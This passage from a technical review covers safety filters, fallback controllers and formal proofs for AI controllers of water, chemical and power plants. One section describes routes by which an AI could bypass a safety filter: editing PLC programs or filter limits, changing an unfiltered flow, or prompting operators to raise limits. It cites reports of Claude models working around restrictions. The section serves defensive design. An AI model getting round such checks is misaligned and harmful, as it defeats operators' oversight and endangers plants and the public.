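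*SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, found this weakness in earlier methods. In their miniature factory, a gripper robot moves horizontally in some steps and may only rotate in another. If it starts moving horizontally during the rotation step, it hits a storage rack, yet the command breaks no rule that covers the whole cycle. Their software, also called SAIN, reads the PLC's program to find the separate states, divides the plant's records by state and sets bounds for each one, such as requiring the horizontal motor to be off during the rotation step.

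Abbas and colleagues tested SAIN with 15 attacks on the factory and two on a simulated chemical plant. SAIN detected all 17, while the rules of Feng and colleagues detected five and a method that also uses timing detected six. On the factory, SAIN wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate changes, compared with 51% for Feng's rules and 25% for the timing method. On the chemical plant, the rates were nearly equal, at 1%, 2% and 1% respectively. The reason for SAIN's advantage is convincing, but its size is uncertain because Abbas and colleagues designed the attacks and rebuilt the competing methods themselves.

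SAIN runs inside the PLC and blocks any outside request to change a variable if the change would break a bound. An AI system that sends setpoints from the supervisory layer makes the same kind of request, so SAIN could check those too. The bounds need updating whenever someone changes the PLC's program. Which bounds apply also depends on the state, so if the valve's position signal is false, SAIN applies the wrong bounds to the level.

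### Readings that are false but consistent

A balance relation can show that readings are consistent with one another without showing that they match the actual state of the plant. If someone falsifies the level and flow readings consistently, the relation still holds and the check raises no alarm. An accidental error, such as a wrong conversion factor that affects every signal, can also go undetected.

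False readings are harder to keep consistent when more equations relate the measurements. Wolsing and colleagues argue that GeCo's equations link most of SWaT's measurements, so an attacker would have to falsify nearly all of them at once and in agreement. This protection still assumes that the attacker can't do that. Abshari and colleagues likewise assume that nobody can compromise every device, and SAIN does not cover tampering with the physical sensors.

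A measurement that does not pass through the same computers is a better solution. If a third sensor measures the level through its own wiring, the software can use the median of the three readings, which one false value can't move far. The sensors should also work on different principles, because identical ones can fail together. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, both are faulty 1 time in 10,000 if the faults are independent. If 5% of the faults have a shared cause, such as the same deposit on both probes, both are faulty about 1 time in 1,700.

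For the most dangerous limits, engineers add a hardwired trip that takes no data from the control network, such as a high-level switch on a tank. The switch can still stick, and because it does nothing during normal operation, operators will find out only if they test it.

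## Enforcing the bound: safety filters and fallback controllers

An engineer who has a rule for the tank and a reading to check against it must still choose what enforces the rule. The table lists the main options. Each relies on a different assumption, so a hazardous plant usually needs more than one.

| Where the bound applies | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
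| Penalties in training | Nothing at any given moment; violations become rarer | Training covered the situations that arise | Little |
| The controller's design | Every plan stays within the bound | An accurate model, and disturbances no larger than assumed | Spare capacity for a worst case that may never come |
| A safety filter on each command | Every command leaves a way to stay within the bound | Fresh readings, an accurate model and enough control authority | Some harmless commands blocked |
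| A switch to a fallback controller | The plant stays where the fallback can recover it | A proven fallback and a timely switch | Poorer control while the fallback runs |
| A safety instrumented system | The process goes to a safe state at a fixed threshold, with a small chance of failure | Working, independent equipment, and a safe state to go to | Lost production |

### What each option can guarantee

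A penalty in training gives the weakest protection because the agent weighs it against its other rewards. Suppose an agent gains 2 points an hour in saved electricity by keeping the town's tank nearly full and loses 1,000 points for each overflow. If a nearly full tank overflows in one hour out of 1,000, the agent loses an average of 1 point an hour to overflows. A perfectly trained agent would therefore keep the tank nearly full, and the tank would overflow about every six weeks. A penalty of a million points would change the agent's choice, but only if it encountered enough overflows in training to learn how likely they are. Some training methods limit total violations instead of penalizing each one, but a limit above zero still permits an occasional overflow.

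The engineer can instead design the controller so that it can't issue a bad command. An agent that can only choose inflows between 0 and 0.2 cubic metres a second can't request 0.4. The predictive controller for pump scheduling described earlier goes further and searches only plans that satisfy the bound. This approach requires a controller with the right structure, which rules out a general-purpose language model.

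A safety filter checks an AI's commands without changing the AI itself. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that scores how much safety margin a proposed command leaves, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that decides when and how the fallback applies. The filter needs a model of the plant, even if the AI learned without one. If that model is accurate, the filter protects the plant from any AI, including one that picks commands at random.

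How much a filter reduces performance depends on how early it intervenes. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that a filter can be "least restrictive", meaning it intervenes only when the AI's command would make the requirement impossible to meet. The proof covers requirements on a whole history of states, so such a filter could in principle enforce a limit like 299 seconds in any ten minutes. But the filter depends on an exact calculation of what is still achievable, and it lets the AI go right up to the boundary, which leaves no room for an error in the model.

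The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the whole controller instead of one command. A complex controller runs the plant most of the time. A small decision program monitors the plant's state and switches to a simple, trusted controller before the plant leaves the region where that controller can recover it. Engineers need to prove the correctness of only the simple controller and the switch, which is a great advantage if the complex controller is a neural network with millions of parameters.

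### One cycle of a safety filter

Suppose a filter checks the tank's inlet valve every 20 seconds. The valve takes 60 seconds to close, and the tank is in its invariant region while $L + 0.6q^2 \le 5$, where $L$ is the level and $q$ is the inflow. The example assumes no outflow and ignores the valve's 10-second delay.

1. Read the state. The sensor shows 4.85 metres and the inflow is 0.2 cubic metres a second. Since the sensor may read 0.05 metres too low, the filter uses 4.90. It also checks the time of the reading, because at full inflow a reading that is a minute old could be 0.3 metres too low.

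2. Predict. The AI asks for the valve to open fully. In 20 seconds the inflow can rise to 0.37 and the level to 4.96 metres.

3. Test. A filter that compared 4.96 with the overflow at 5 metres would approve the command. But closing the valve from there takes 44 seconds and raises the level by another 0.08 metres, so the tank would spill almost 4 cubic metres. The command fails.

4. Alter or block. The largest inflow that passes the test is 0.29, so the filter sends that. A simpler filter would block the request and leave the valve where it is, which also passes.

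5. Log. The filter records the reading, the request and the command that it sent. If it starts to intervene more often, either the AI or the plant has probably changed.

6. Hand over. If the reading is too old, the calculation fails or no command passes, the filter gives the valve to the fallback controller.

The replacement command in step 4 has to pass the same test as the original, because keeping the current setting can also be unsafe. If the valve is fully open when the level is at 4.80 metres, leaving it open for one more cycle makes an overflow unavoidable.

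Blocking can also leave the plant stuck. An AI that receives the same readings after a refusal may repeat its request, and the filter will refuse it again. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of deadlock among the open problems of strict filters. The tank stays safe, but it may not fill before the morning peak. Under a sensible handover rule, an operator is therefore also called after, say, ten refusals in a row.

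### Switching while the fallback can still recover

*Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows that a filter's guarantee holds for any fallback controller, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will succeed. A poor fallback has to take over earlier. At full inflow, a fallback that closes the tank's valve in 60 seconds must take over by the time the level reaches 4.85 metres, while one that needs 120 seconds must do so by 4.70 metres.

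In the cooled reactor, the fallback controller can bring the temperature down from anywhere below 90 °C with full cooling. But if the AI has shut off the cooling and the fallback needs five minutes to restore it, the reaction keeps heating the reactor in the meantime, so the fallback must take over by about 87 °C. At 89 °C the reactor is still below the boundary, but it will pass 90 °C before full cooling returns, and the fallback will then be unable to bring the temperature down.

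*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls physical machines, lists what a safe switch requires: a justified region from which the fallback can recover, enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for giving control back. The last is easy to neglect. The fallback in Darmstadt returns control as soon as the buffer temperature is back in range. If the agent keeps pushing the temperature up, control could switch back and forth every few minutes at 85 °C, starting and stopping a boiler each time. Returning control only below 80 °C, and after a minimum time, would prevent this.

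The event that triggers the switch to a fallback controller may also disable that controller. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers a robot whose estimate of its own state has become unreliable. The fallback can use only the measurements that still work, and a naive fallback can create new hazards. The paper's method therefore restricts normal operation so that a workable fallback always exists. For example, a natural fallback for a flying robot is to land, which requires it to stay close enough to a landing place throughout its flight.

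The tank has the same problem if its level sensor fails. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow without a level reading, but at 4.5 metres the tank holds only 90 cubic metres more than the fire reserve, and peak demand uses that up in three minutes. A better fallback is to match the inflow to the metered outflow. With a 1% meter error, the level then drifts by at most 0.18 metres an hour, which gives an operator at least an hour to reach the site.

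### When "off" is not a safe state

For a metal press, the best fallback is to cut the power. A spring-loaded brake then stops the ram in a fraction of a second and holds it there. The stopped press cannot hurt anyone, and leaving it off for a week causes no harm beyond lost production.

A power grid has no such state. In the earlier example, one AI controller is discharging 30 batteries of 100 MW each. If a filter detects a fault and switches them all off, the 40 GW grid loses 3 GW at once. The frequency falls at 0.375 Hz per second and uses up the 0.8 Hz margin in about two seconds. It would be much safer to hold the output steady and then reduce it over ten minutes while other plants take over. During that time each battery can respond to the frequency at its own terminals without a central controller.

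A hospital needs its water to keep flowing. A dialysis machine typically uses about half a litre a minute for four hours, and the fire sprinklers need pressure at all times. If the AI that runs the hospital's pumps fails, the fallback should run them at a fixed speed that keeps the pressure above the minimum. Water stored on the roof can supply the building during the changeover.

Switching a device off can be safe for only a limited time. Stopping the sodium hydroxide pump at a waterworks for an hour prevents an overdose and does little harm. If the pump stays off for weeks, the water becomes more corrosive and may dissolve lead from the pipes. The engineer therefore has to specify a safe state for each device and each hazard, with a time limit where needed.

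Many systems hold the last command when they lose contact with the supervisor. That works for a temperature setpoint on a slow heating network, but a valve that stays at its last position will overfill the tank once demand drops.

### A runtime shield on a simulated power grid

Reinforcement-learning researchers often call a filter that rejects unsafe actions a shield. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on Grid2Op, a simulator in which a program operates a transmission grid in steps that usually represent five minutes each. Each run ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 steps, about 17 simulated hours.

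The agents trained on a small 14-node grid. At each step they could do nothing or disconnect one line, which can relieve an overloaded line by rerouting power. One agent chose these actions directly. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy chose a goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer carried it out. Malik left the safety limits out of the reward and relied on the shield to enforce them.

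The shield simulated the grid one step ahead. If it predicted that an action would load a line above 98% of its thermal limit, it rejected the action and did nothing instead. Malik also describes a version with a 100% limit that looks for a similar but safe action, so it isn't entirely clear which rule each experiment used.

In the stress test, Malik forced a line out of service and averaged 20 runs:

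| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the ordinary agent's survival time, but it did not enforce the bound. The average peak was still 14% above the limit, even though the shield blocked more than 23 actions in each run, probably because doing nothing does not help a line that is already overloaded. The hierarchical agent needed the shield only once in four runs, so most of its advantage must have come from better decisions. Malik does not report a stress test of the hierarchical agent without the shield, which would have settled this. Replacing the shield with a stricter filter based on the barrier rule gave a peak of 83% and no blocked actions.

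Without a forced outage, the ordinary agent survived an average of 164 steps unshielded and 188 with the shield. An agent choosing random actions behind a shield survived only 102. A filter can block harmful actions, but when keeping the grid running requires intervention, a competent controller must also choose the right action.

Malik then ran the controllers on grids that they had not trained on. On one of them, the full system survived 190 steps with a peak loading of 84%. The hardest test was meant to be a larger grid with 59 lines:

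| Controller on the larger grid | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Ordinary agent with filter | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical agent | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Hierarchical agent with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The results on the larger grid do not support Malik's conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning is insufficient for grid control and that structure makes a controller transfer to a new grid. The ordinary agent survived every run with no protection, and its peak loading was one percentage point higher than the full system's. Adding the filter made its loading slightly worse.

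The shield also predicted the effect of each action with the simulator's own model and knew the complete state of the grid, neither of which is possible on a real grid. A real operator's model can miss an open switch, and some measurements arrive late or not at all. Malik acknowledges that a real installation would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator.

The shield also predicts only one step ahead, so it can approve an action that leads to an overload two steps later. The tank at 4.96 metres had the same problem, because it was already too late to stop it filling. The shield checked line loading and whether an action would split the grid, but not voltage or whether the grid could survive the loss of another line. It would therefore not have detected the rising voltage that brought down the Iberian grid.

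### Two controllers on real equipment

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is one of the earliest detailed accounts of such safeguards in use. In 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018, its successor controlled the cooling directly.

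Every five minutes, software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use and temperature that would follow from different actions, and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence. The local control system then checked the chosen action against a separate set of constraints. This second check still worked if the cloud software sent something wrong. If the AI violated a constraint, the system moved smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

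Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings in return. Even so, the gain in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Cooling suits this design because buildings and chilled water change temperature slowly. On the 40 GW grid, by contrast, losing one power station would use up the frequency margin dozens of times over within one five-minute cycle.

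The trial at JSR's chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, gave the AI more direct control. For 35 days in January and February 2022, a reinforcement-learning program operated two valves on a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had been setting both valves by hand because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady when the weather changed. The AI set the valve positions directly, with no conventional controller in between.

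Yokogawa (2022), which built the system, reports that before the trial the program learned on a simulator the partners had built from the plant's design data. The partners then ran it on past records to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data to see whether experienced operators agreed with it. During the live-data stage, the operators entered its valve settings by hand. During the trial, the plant kept its emergency shut-off devices and its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The partners had also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

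The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control and no problems in summer or winter. An undated customer account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, adds that the AI keeps the level within 5% of its target and that the customer would like 2%. Operators were able to stop the AI, but during the first 35 days they rang their manager several times to ask whether they could, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A fallback that depends on a person pressing a button therefore needs a written rule for when to press it.

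The 2023 announcement presents it as a strength that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But according to the customer account, a new version with better stability went into use in April 2022, after that shutdown. The Yokkaichi results therefore don't prove that it is safe to reuse a model after changing the plant.

Neither Google nor Yokogawa says how often the safeguards had to intervene. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether the AI stayed within its bounds unaided or the safeguards kept it there.

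### Keeping the AI from going around the filter

A filter checks only the commands that pass through it. If an AI sends setpoints through a filter but can also log in to the workstation that engineers use to program the PLC, it can change the valve program, or the filter's own limits, without sending a forbidden setpoint. The AI doesn't need to intend harm to do this. It may just be trying to finish a task that the filter has blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions in this way, for instance to reach data that required a fee.

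The first protection is to let the AI's account write only to a short list of setpoints. The filter should run on a separate device whose limits only a person on site can change. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks loading a new program over the network, but it protects the filter only if someone locks the switch and removes the key. If the AI needs plant data for other work, it can read a copy outside the control network.

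An AI can bypass a filter physically, by changing a variable that the filter doesn't limit. Suppose a waterworks treats 200 cubic metres an hour and a filter limits the sodium hydroxide pump to 20 kilograms an hour, which gives a concentration of 100 mg/L. If the AI also controls the flow of water and cuts it to 50 cubic metres an hour, the concentration can rise to 400 mg/L while the dosing pump stays within its limit. The filter therefore has to limit the ratio of the two flows, which requires checking the commands to both pumps.

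An AI can also get around the filter if an operator raises a limit because the AI recommends it. Requiring approval from a second person who has not seen the AI's recommendation makes this less likely, but it also slows down changes that the plant needs.

Which computer the AI runs on also matters. In November 2026 the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa added AI functions to its standard product, CENTUM R7.02 (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), from the AI-written news service Le Fil IA, reports that the AI control block runs inside the same controller that executes the plant's ordinary control loops. This makes it easy for operators to supervise the AI and switch back to conventional control. But a fault that stops the controller could stop the AI and its fallback together, so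 the plant still needs a safety instrumented system with separate logic.

The most independent limits contain no software. A steel plate with a hole in it, bolted into a tank's inlet pipe, can hold the inflow to 0.3 cubic metres a second whatever anyone does to the programs. The same limit applies when the town is drawing 0.5 cubic metres a second, so the tank's water level falls.

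## Proving that the controlled system stays within its bounds

A filter can keep the town's tank from overflowing in a thousand simulated days and still fail on the next, because each simulation tests only one starting level and one pattern of demand. According to Albustami and colleagues, engineers test grid controllers almost entirely by simulation, choosing a few events and checking whether frequency and voltage stay within limits. A proof covers every case in a stated range, so it doesn't depend on which events engineers choose, but it applies only to the plant that its equations describe.

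### What a proof covers

A safety proof for a controlled plant depends on five things. For the tank they could be:

- a model, in which the floor area is 100 square metres and the inlet valve closes in 60 seconds
- the starting states, which are all those in the invariant region
- the disturbances, here any pattern of demand, including none
- the controller, a filter that starts closing the valve at the region's boundary
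- the time span, which is unlimited

These assumptions imply that the water never rises above 5 metres. If the valve actually takes 90 seconds, or the filter starts when the tank is already outside the region, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

People also use "verified" for proofs about quite different objects:

| Object of the proof | Example for the tank | What can still go wrong |
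|---|---|---|
| The plant model under a control rule | Following the rule from any permitted state prevents an overflow | The software doesn't follow the rule, or the plant differs from the model |
| The neural controller | Above 4.8 metres, the network never requests more than 0.2 cubic metres a second | That inflow may still be too much for the tank |
| The code | For every possible sensor value, the program sends the command that the rule requires | The rule is wrong |

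An engineer who relies on a safety filter needs a proof of the filter's rule and a proof of the code that applies it. A proof about the neural network is necessary only if nothing checks the network's commands. A supplier that advertises a "formally verified" controller may have only one of these three proofs.

### How reachability analysis works

Reachability analysis computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can enter, by advancing a range of states through time instead of a single one.

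With no outflow and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the barrier rule for the earlier tank with the ideal valve permits an inflow of up to 5 − $L$ cubic metres a second, where $L$ is the level in metres. Suppose the level starts anywhere between 4.6 and 4.8 metres, and the controller sets the inflow to this limit every 20 seconds. In each interval, the level rises by 0.2 metres for every cubic metre a second of inflow.

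A rough calculation treats the level and the inflow as separate ranges. At the start the inflow is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the highest possible level after 20 seconds is 4.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 4.88 metres. This is too pessimistic, because the rule permits an inflow of 0.4 only when the level is 4.6. The error grows with each step:

| Time | True range of levels (m) | Range from the rough calculation (m) |
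|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.60 to 4.80 | 4.60 to 4.80 |
| 20 s | 4.68 to 4.84 | 4.64 to 4.88 |
| 40 s | 4.74 to 4.87 | 4.66 to 4.95 |
| 60 s | 4.80 to 4.90 | 4.67 to 5.02 |

After a minute the rough calculation can no longer rule out an overflow, although the tank is perfectly safe.

Better software tracks how the quantities depend on one another. A common way to do this is with a zonotope, a shape that describes all the quantities in terms of shared unknowns. Here the level is 4.7 + 0.1$s$ and the inflow is 0.3 − 0.1$s$, where $s$ is the same unknown number between −1 and 1 in both. Twenty seconds later the level is 4.76 + 0.08$s$, which gives the exact range.

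Most plants have curved relationships that no zonotope can follow exactly, so the software replaces each curve with a straight line and widens the set by the largest error the line could cause. Any other approximation it makes must also never shrink the set. If the enlarged set stays within the limits, the true set does too. If the enlarged set crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may be unsafe or the calculation may have been too coarse.

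Simulation, by contrast, can underestimate the range of states the plant can reach. Fifty simulated runs cover only some of those states, and the worst one may lie between the runs.

The widening also accumulates, so many reachability proofs cover only seconds. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, compares reachability analysis with barrier certificates, which prove that the system can't cross a boundary in the space of its states. Reachability software is easier to use, but its result holds only up to the time horizon. A barrier certificate has no time limit, but an expert has to find a suitable boundary.

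### A proof that allows for any command

Castellanos and colleagues used barrier certificates on SWaT, the small water-treatment plant in Singapore. They modelled three connected stages from physical principles, with water levels that change continuously and pumps and valves that switch between states. They then proved four results:

1. The original plant is safe if every device follows its commands.
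2. It is unsafe if an attacker controls one actuator.
3. It stays safe with one compromised actuator after changes to the PLCs' logic and to some physical parameters.
4. It is unsafe with two or more compromised actuators, whatever the PLCs do.

The proof for the modified plant holds for any sequence of commands the attacker sends to the compromised valve or pump. It is equally useful for AI control, because an engineer can treat a valve run by an AI as the compromised actuator without having to predict what the AI will do.

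The fourth result limits how much equipment such an AI may run. On the town's tank, if an AI holds the inlet open, a PLC that controls a second shut-off valve can still stop the flow, but it can't if the AI controls both valves. The proof covers false commands but not false sensor readings, so it doesn't apply to an AI that can also alter the level signal.

### Why voltage is harder to bound than frequency

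The tank's level can't jump, and neither can a grid's frequency, but voltage can, because the network equations fix it at each instant.

For a single high-voltage line, the voltage-drop formula reduces to roughly

$$V \approx V_s - XQ,$$

where $V_s$ is the sending voltage, $X$ the reactance and $Q$ the reactive power delivered. With $X$ = 0.10, a sudden rise of 0.3 in $Q$ lowers the voltage by 0.03 p.u. before any controller can act. If the same rise takes half a second, the voltage falls at 0.06 p.u. per second, and a generator that can raise $V_s$ at that rate can cancel the fall. The rate of change is

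$$\frac{dV}{dt} \approx \frac{dV_s}{dt} - X\frac{dQ}{dt}.$$

A proof about voltage therefore needs an assumption about how fast loads can change, as well as how large they can get. A real network has an equation like this for every node, and all of them have to hold at the same time.

Albustami and colleagues found that many earlier methods avoided the problem by eliminating the network equations. The resulting model is smaller and convenient for work on frequency, but it no longer contains the voltages. Their paper, *Power System CBFs*, keeps all the equations.

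The controllers inside each power station add to the difficulty, because each lag between the command and the voltage adds a derivative to the rule. The rule for frequency required three derivatives on both of the paper's test grids, while the rule for voltage required four on one and five on the other. Each extra derivative requires another assumption about how smoothly the load varies.

### Combining the filter with an advance proof

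A safety filter checks the existing controllers' commands every 20 milliseconds. A theorem guarantees that frequency and voltage stay within their limits if some permitted command exists at every moment and the grid stays in the region where the model's equations are valid.

The filter can test at each step whether a permitted command exists for a given limit, but it can't guarantee that one will exist a second later. Before the grid runs, a reachability calculation therefore computes every state the grid could enter and checks that none breaks a limit.

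This calculation either assumes that the filter passes every command unchanged or lets the filter's command take any value in its permitted range. Both approaches are sound in the right circumstances, but neither accounts for the filter's ability to choose good commands. The second would prove more than the safety of this filter, since it would also cover a faulty filter or an AI that sent random commands within the same range.

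The proof has to limit how sharply the load can change, and Albustami and colleagues had to choose that limit by judgement because it cannot be derived mathematically. They considered only loads that stay close to a forecast, with a total deviation of 1%. They did not use the sharpest change in the test because a load that kept up the test's peak fourth derivative for 1.5 seconds would grow to about 4,000 times its normal size. They argue that utilities also judge their margins against forecast errors, but utilities must prepare for the loss of a power station too, which is not a forecast error.

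### What the proof certified

They certified one case on each of two standard test grids. One is the Kundur system, a textbook grid with four generators in two areas. The other is the 39-bus system, which is modelled on the New England grid and has ten generators. A bus is a node where lines, generators or loads connect.

| | Kundur system | 39-bus system |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded quantity | Voltage at four buses | Speed of ten generators |
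| Limits | 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. | Within 0.5 Hz of nominal |
| Disturbance | Load rises 2% in 0.4 s | Load rises 2% in 0.8 s |
| Forecast error | 1% | 1% |
| Time covered | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Smallest margin | 0.013 p.u. | 0.400 Hz |

These are proofs about detailed models. The 39-bus model, for example, has more than 170 variables fixed by the network and controller equations. All 50 simulated runs in each case stayed inside the computed set, which is a useful check on the software.

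The disturbances were mild, though. A margin of 0.400 Hz means that frequency moved by at most 0.1 Hz. In simulation on the same grid, the generators' ordinary controls kept frequency within the limits without the filter, even after a generator tripped. The computed voltage came closer to its limit, partly because the calculation itself widens the set of possible voltages. At one bus this set was 0.052 p.u. wide at the end, about half the permitted band, so the true margin is probably larger than 0.013 p.u.

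The time spans covered are also short. The 39-bus calculation covered 2.5 seconds, whereas 27 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the final collapse in the Iberian blackout. The calculation took about 8 minutes, which is acceptable for a study done in advance but about 200 times too slow to run alongside the grid.

### What it could not certify

Harder tests broke the theorem's first condition, because at some moments no permitted command could satisfy every rule. Albustami and colleagues could then only simulate the grid with the filter running. For voltage, the paper measures safety by

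$$h = (V - 0.95)(1.05 - V),$$

which is negative outside the band. A similar measure applies to frequency. The table converts the results into ordinary units, taking nominal frequency as 60 Hz.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Kundur: a generator trips | Frequency deviates by 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz, still outside the 0.5 Hz limit |
| 39-bus: load rises 15% in 1 s | Lowest voltage about 0.84 p.u. | About 0.92 p.u., still below 0.95 |
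| 39-bus: load rises 20% in 2 s | Voltage collapses after 2.6 s | No collapse in 3.8 s; lowest voltage about 0.91 p.u. |

In the 15% test, the worst violation fell by a factor of 5.6 on the paper's measure, from 0.023 to 0.004. That measure depends on the square of the deviation, so the voltage itself improved less. The largest shortfall below the voltage limit shrank by a factor of about 3.5, from 0.11 p.u. to 0.03 p.u.

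Preventing the collapse in the 20% test is the paper's most valuable practical result, but it is not proven. An operator would accept a voltage of 0.91 p.u. for a few seconds to avoid a blackout. But a relay set to trip below 0.95 p.u. could disconnect equipment in that time, and the model does not include relays.

The filter kept all monitored voltages and frequencies within their limits in one demanding simulation, a 5% load rise on the Kundur system. Without it, the voltage would have fallen to about 0.905 p.u. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the unfiltered voltage stayed above 0.95 p.u. in an earlier test that the paper describes as using the same load rise.

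The proofs and simulations also leave out much of what happens on a working grid:

- The filter supervised voltage at only seven of the 39 buses. It can't supervise buses without a generator, and the paper excluded two generator buses because they were already below 0.95 p.u. at the start.
- The model leaves out hard limiters, which stop a controller's output at a maximum, and Albustami and colleagues chose tests that would avoid them. Limiters matter most in an emergency, when controllers reach their maximum output.
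- They tested a property that the theorem requires at 30 random points near normal operation, not throughout the region.
- The filter usually finished within its 20 milliseconds, but in the 20% test one step took 87. The longer a command stays unchanged, the further the grid can move past a limit before the next correction.

The method is also hard to apply to large grids, because it has to solve the network equations symbolically once for each grid. This took seconds for about 60 variables and minutes for 170, but didn't finish in practical time for a 140-bus system with about 600 variables. A national grid has thousands of buses. The paper suggests dividing a large grid into parts and proving the bounds for each part separately, but an engineer would then have to assume limits on how much each part can affect its neighbours.

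### Proving a neural controller safe

Neural networks have a simple structure that makes some proofs possible. Many are built from units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise; such a unit is called a ReLU. Consider a tiny network that chooses the tank's inflow from its level:

$$q = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}(L - 4) + \text{ReLU}(L - 4.5).$$

At every level from 4.6 to 5 metres, the terms cancel and the inflow is zero. A verifier that bounds each unit separately doesn't account for this cancellation. It calculates that the first unit outputs 0.6 to 1.0 and the second 0.1 to 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the inflow. Splitting the levels into four equal ranges lowers the bound to 0.1, and splitting them into forty lowers it to 0.01.

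Practical verifiers combine bounding and splitting much more efficiently, but the work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations. A language model is much larger and takes text as input, for which it is hard to write down a range of plausible values. An engineer who has to bound a language model's commands is better off with a proof like the one for SWaT, which holds for any command.

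We also learn little about the plant by bounding the network's output. An inflow of 0.2 cubic metres a second is harmless when the water level is 4 metres but dangerous when it is 4.99. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) mainly argues that correctness depends on how the controller and its environment affect each other over time, and that it increasingly involves controllers that remember earlier events. If a controller has a memory, the starting state includes the contents of that memory, so the proof has to cover every memory the controller could have built up.

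Kamal and colleagues proved a different property of the neural network that draws extra power from wind turbines. They showed that it is stable, meaning that the frequency settles after a disturbance. Their proof uses a function that acts like stored energy:

$$V(x) = x^{\top} P x,$$

where $x$ lists four deviations from normal, including the generator's speed, and $P$ is a matrix chosen so that $V$ is positive whenever anything deviates. If $V$ shrinks at every time step, the deviations die away. The proof replaces each unit in the network with any function whose output stays between two straight lines. This covers many more networks than the real one, so the approximation errs on the safe side. The training process enforces the condition as it adjusts the network, so the finished controller comes with its proof.

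A stable system can still let the frequency fall too far before it settles. The reverse can also happen, as Kamal and colleagues showed with a simpler controller that kept the first dip within the limit and then became unstable. They proved that their neural network keeps the system stable, but they used only simulations to check the frequency limit. The network learned from examples that use as little wind power as possible, so it lets the frequency fall almost to the limit. In some simulations on the simplified model, small errors in its output pushed the frequency slightly past the limit. The researchers suggest a stricter limit to allow for these errors, but choosing how much stricter would require knowing how large the errors can get.

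The proof also covers only a simplified linear model with a single controller. On the more detailed simulated microgrid, the frequency limit was 59.5 Hz. After a loss of 0.75 MW, frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural network and to about 59.5 Hz with it. On that microgrid, Kamal and colleagues added a rule that sets very small commands to zero and also tested two neural controllers at once, but the stability proof covers neither change.

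*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) instead checks a learned controller's output while the grid runs. A model trained on past operating records proposes new power setpoints for generators, and a separate layer checks them against a physical model of the grid. The paper criticises related reinforcement-learning methods for relying on soft penalties. Its own checks use sensitivities, which measure how much each quantity changes when a command changes slightly. Sensitivities are accurate only near one operating point, so they can't by themselves replace a reachability proof over a range of disturbances.

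### Machine-written proofs of code

A program can implement a correct rule incorrectly. Suppose a filter contains the instruction "close the valve if the level is above 4.75 metres", and a broken sensor returns the value "not a number". In most programming languages, the comparison is then false, so the valve stays open. Tests may never include that value. Trying to prove the program correct for every possible input would expose the error, as long as the specification requires the valve to close when the reading is invalid.

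Until recently such proofs took experts years, so few control programs had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them.

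A language model's mistakes do little harm when it writes a proof, because a small, separate program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI then has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Engineers therefore don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The proof can also be too long for anyone to read in full. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for one project.

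According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor (RISC-V) running Linux. Within those conditions the programs finish normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions, but the guarantees do not show that the libraries are free of bugs.

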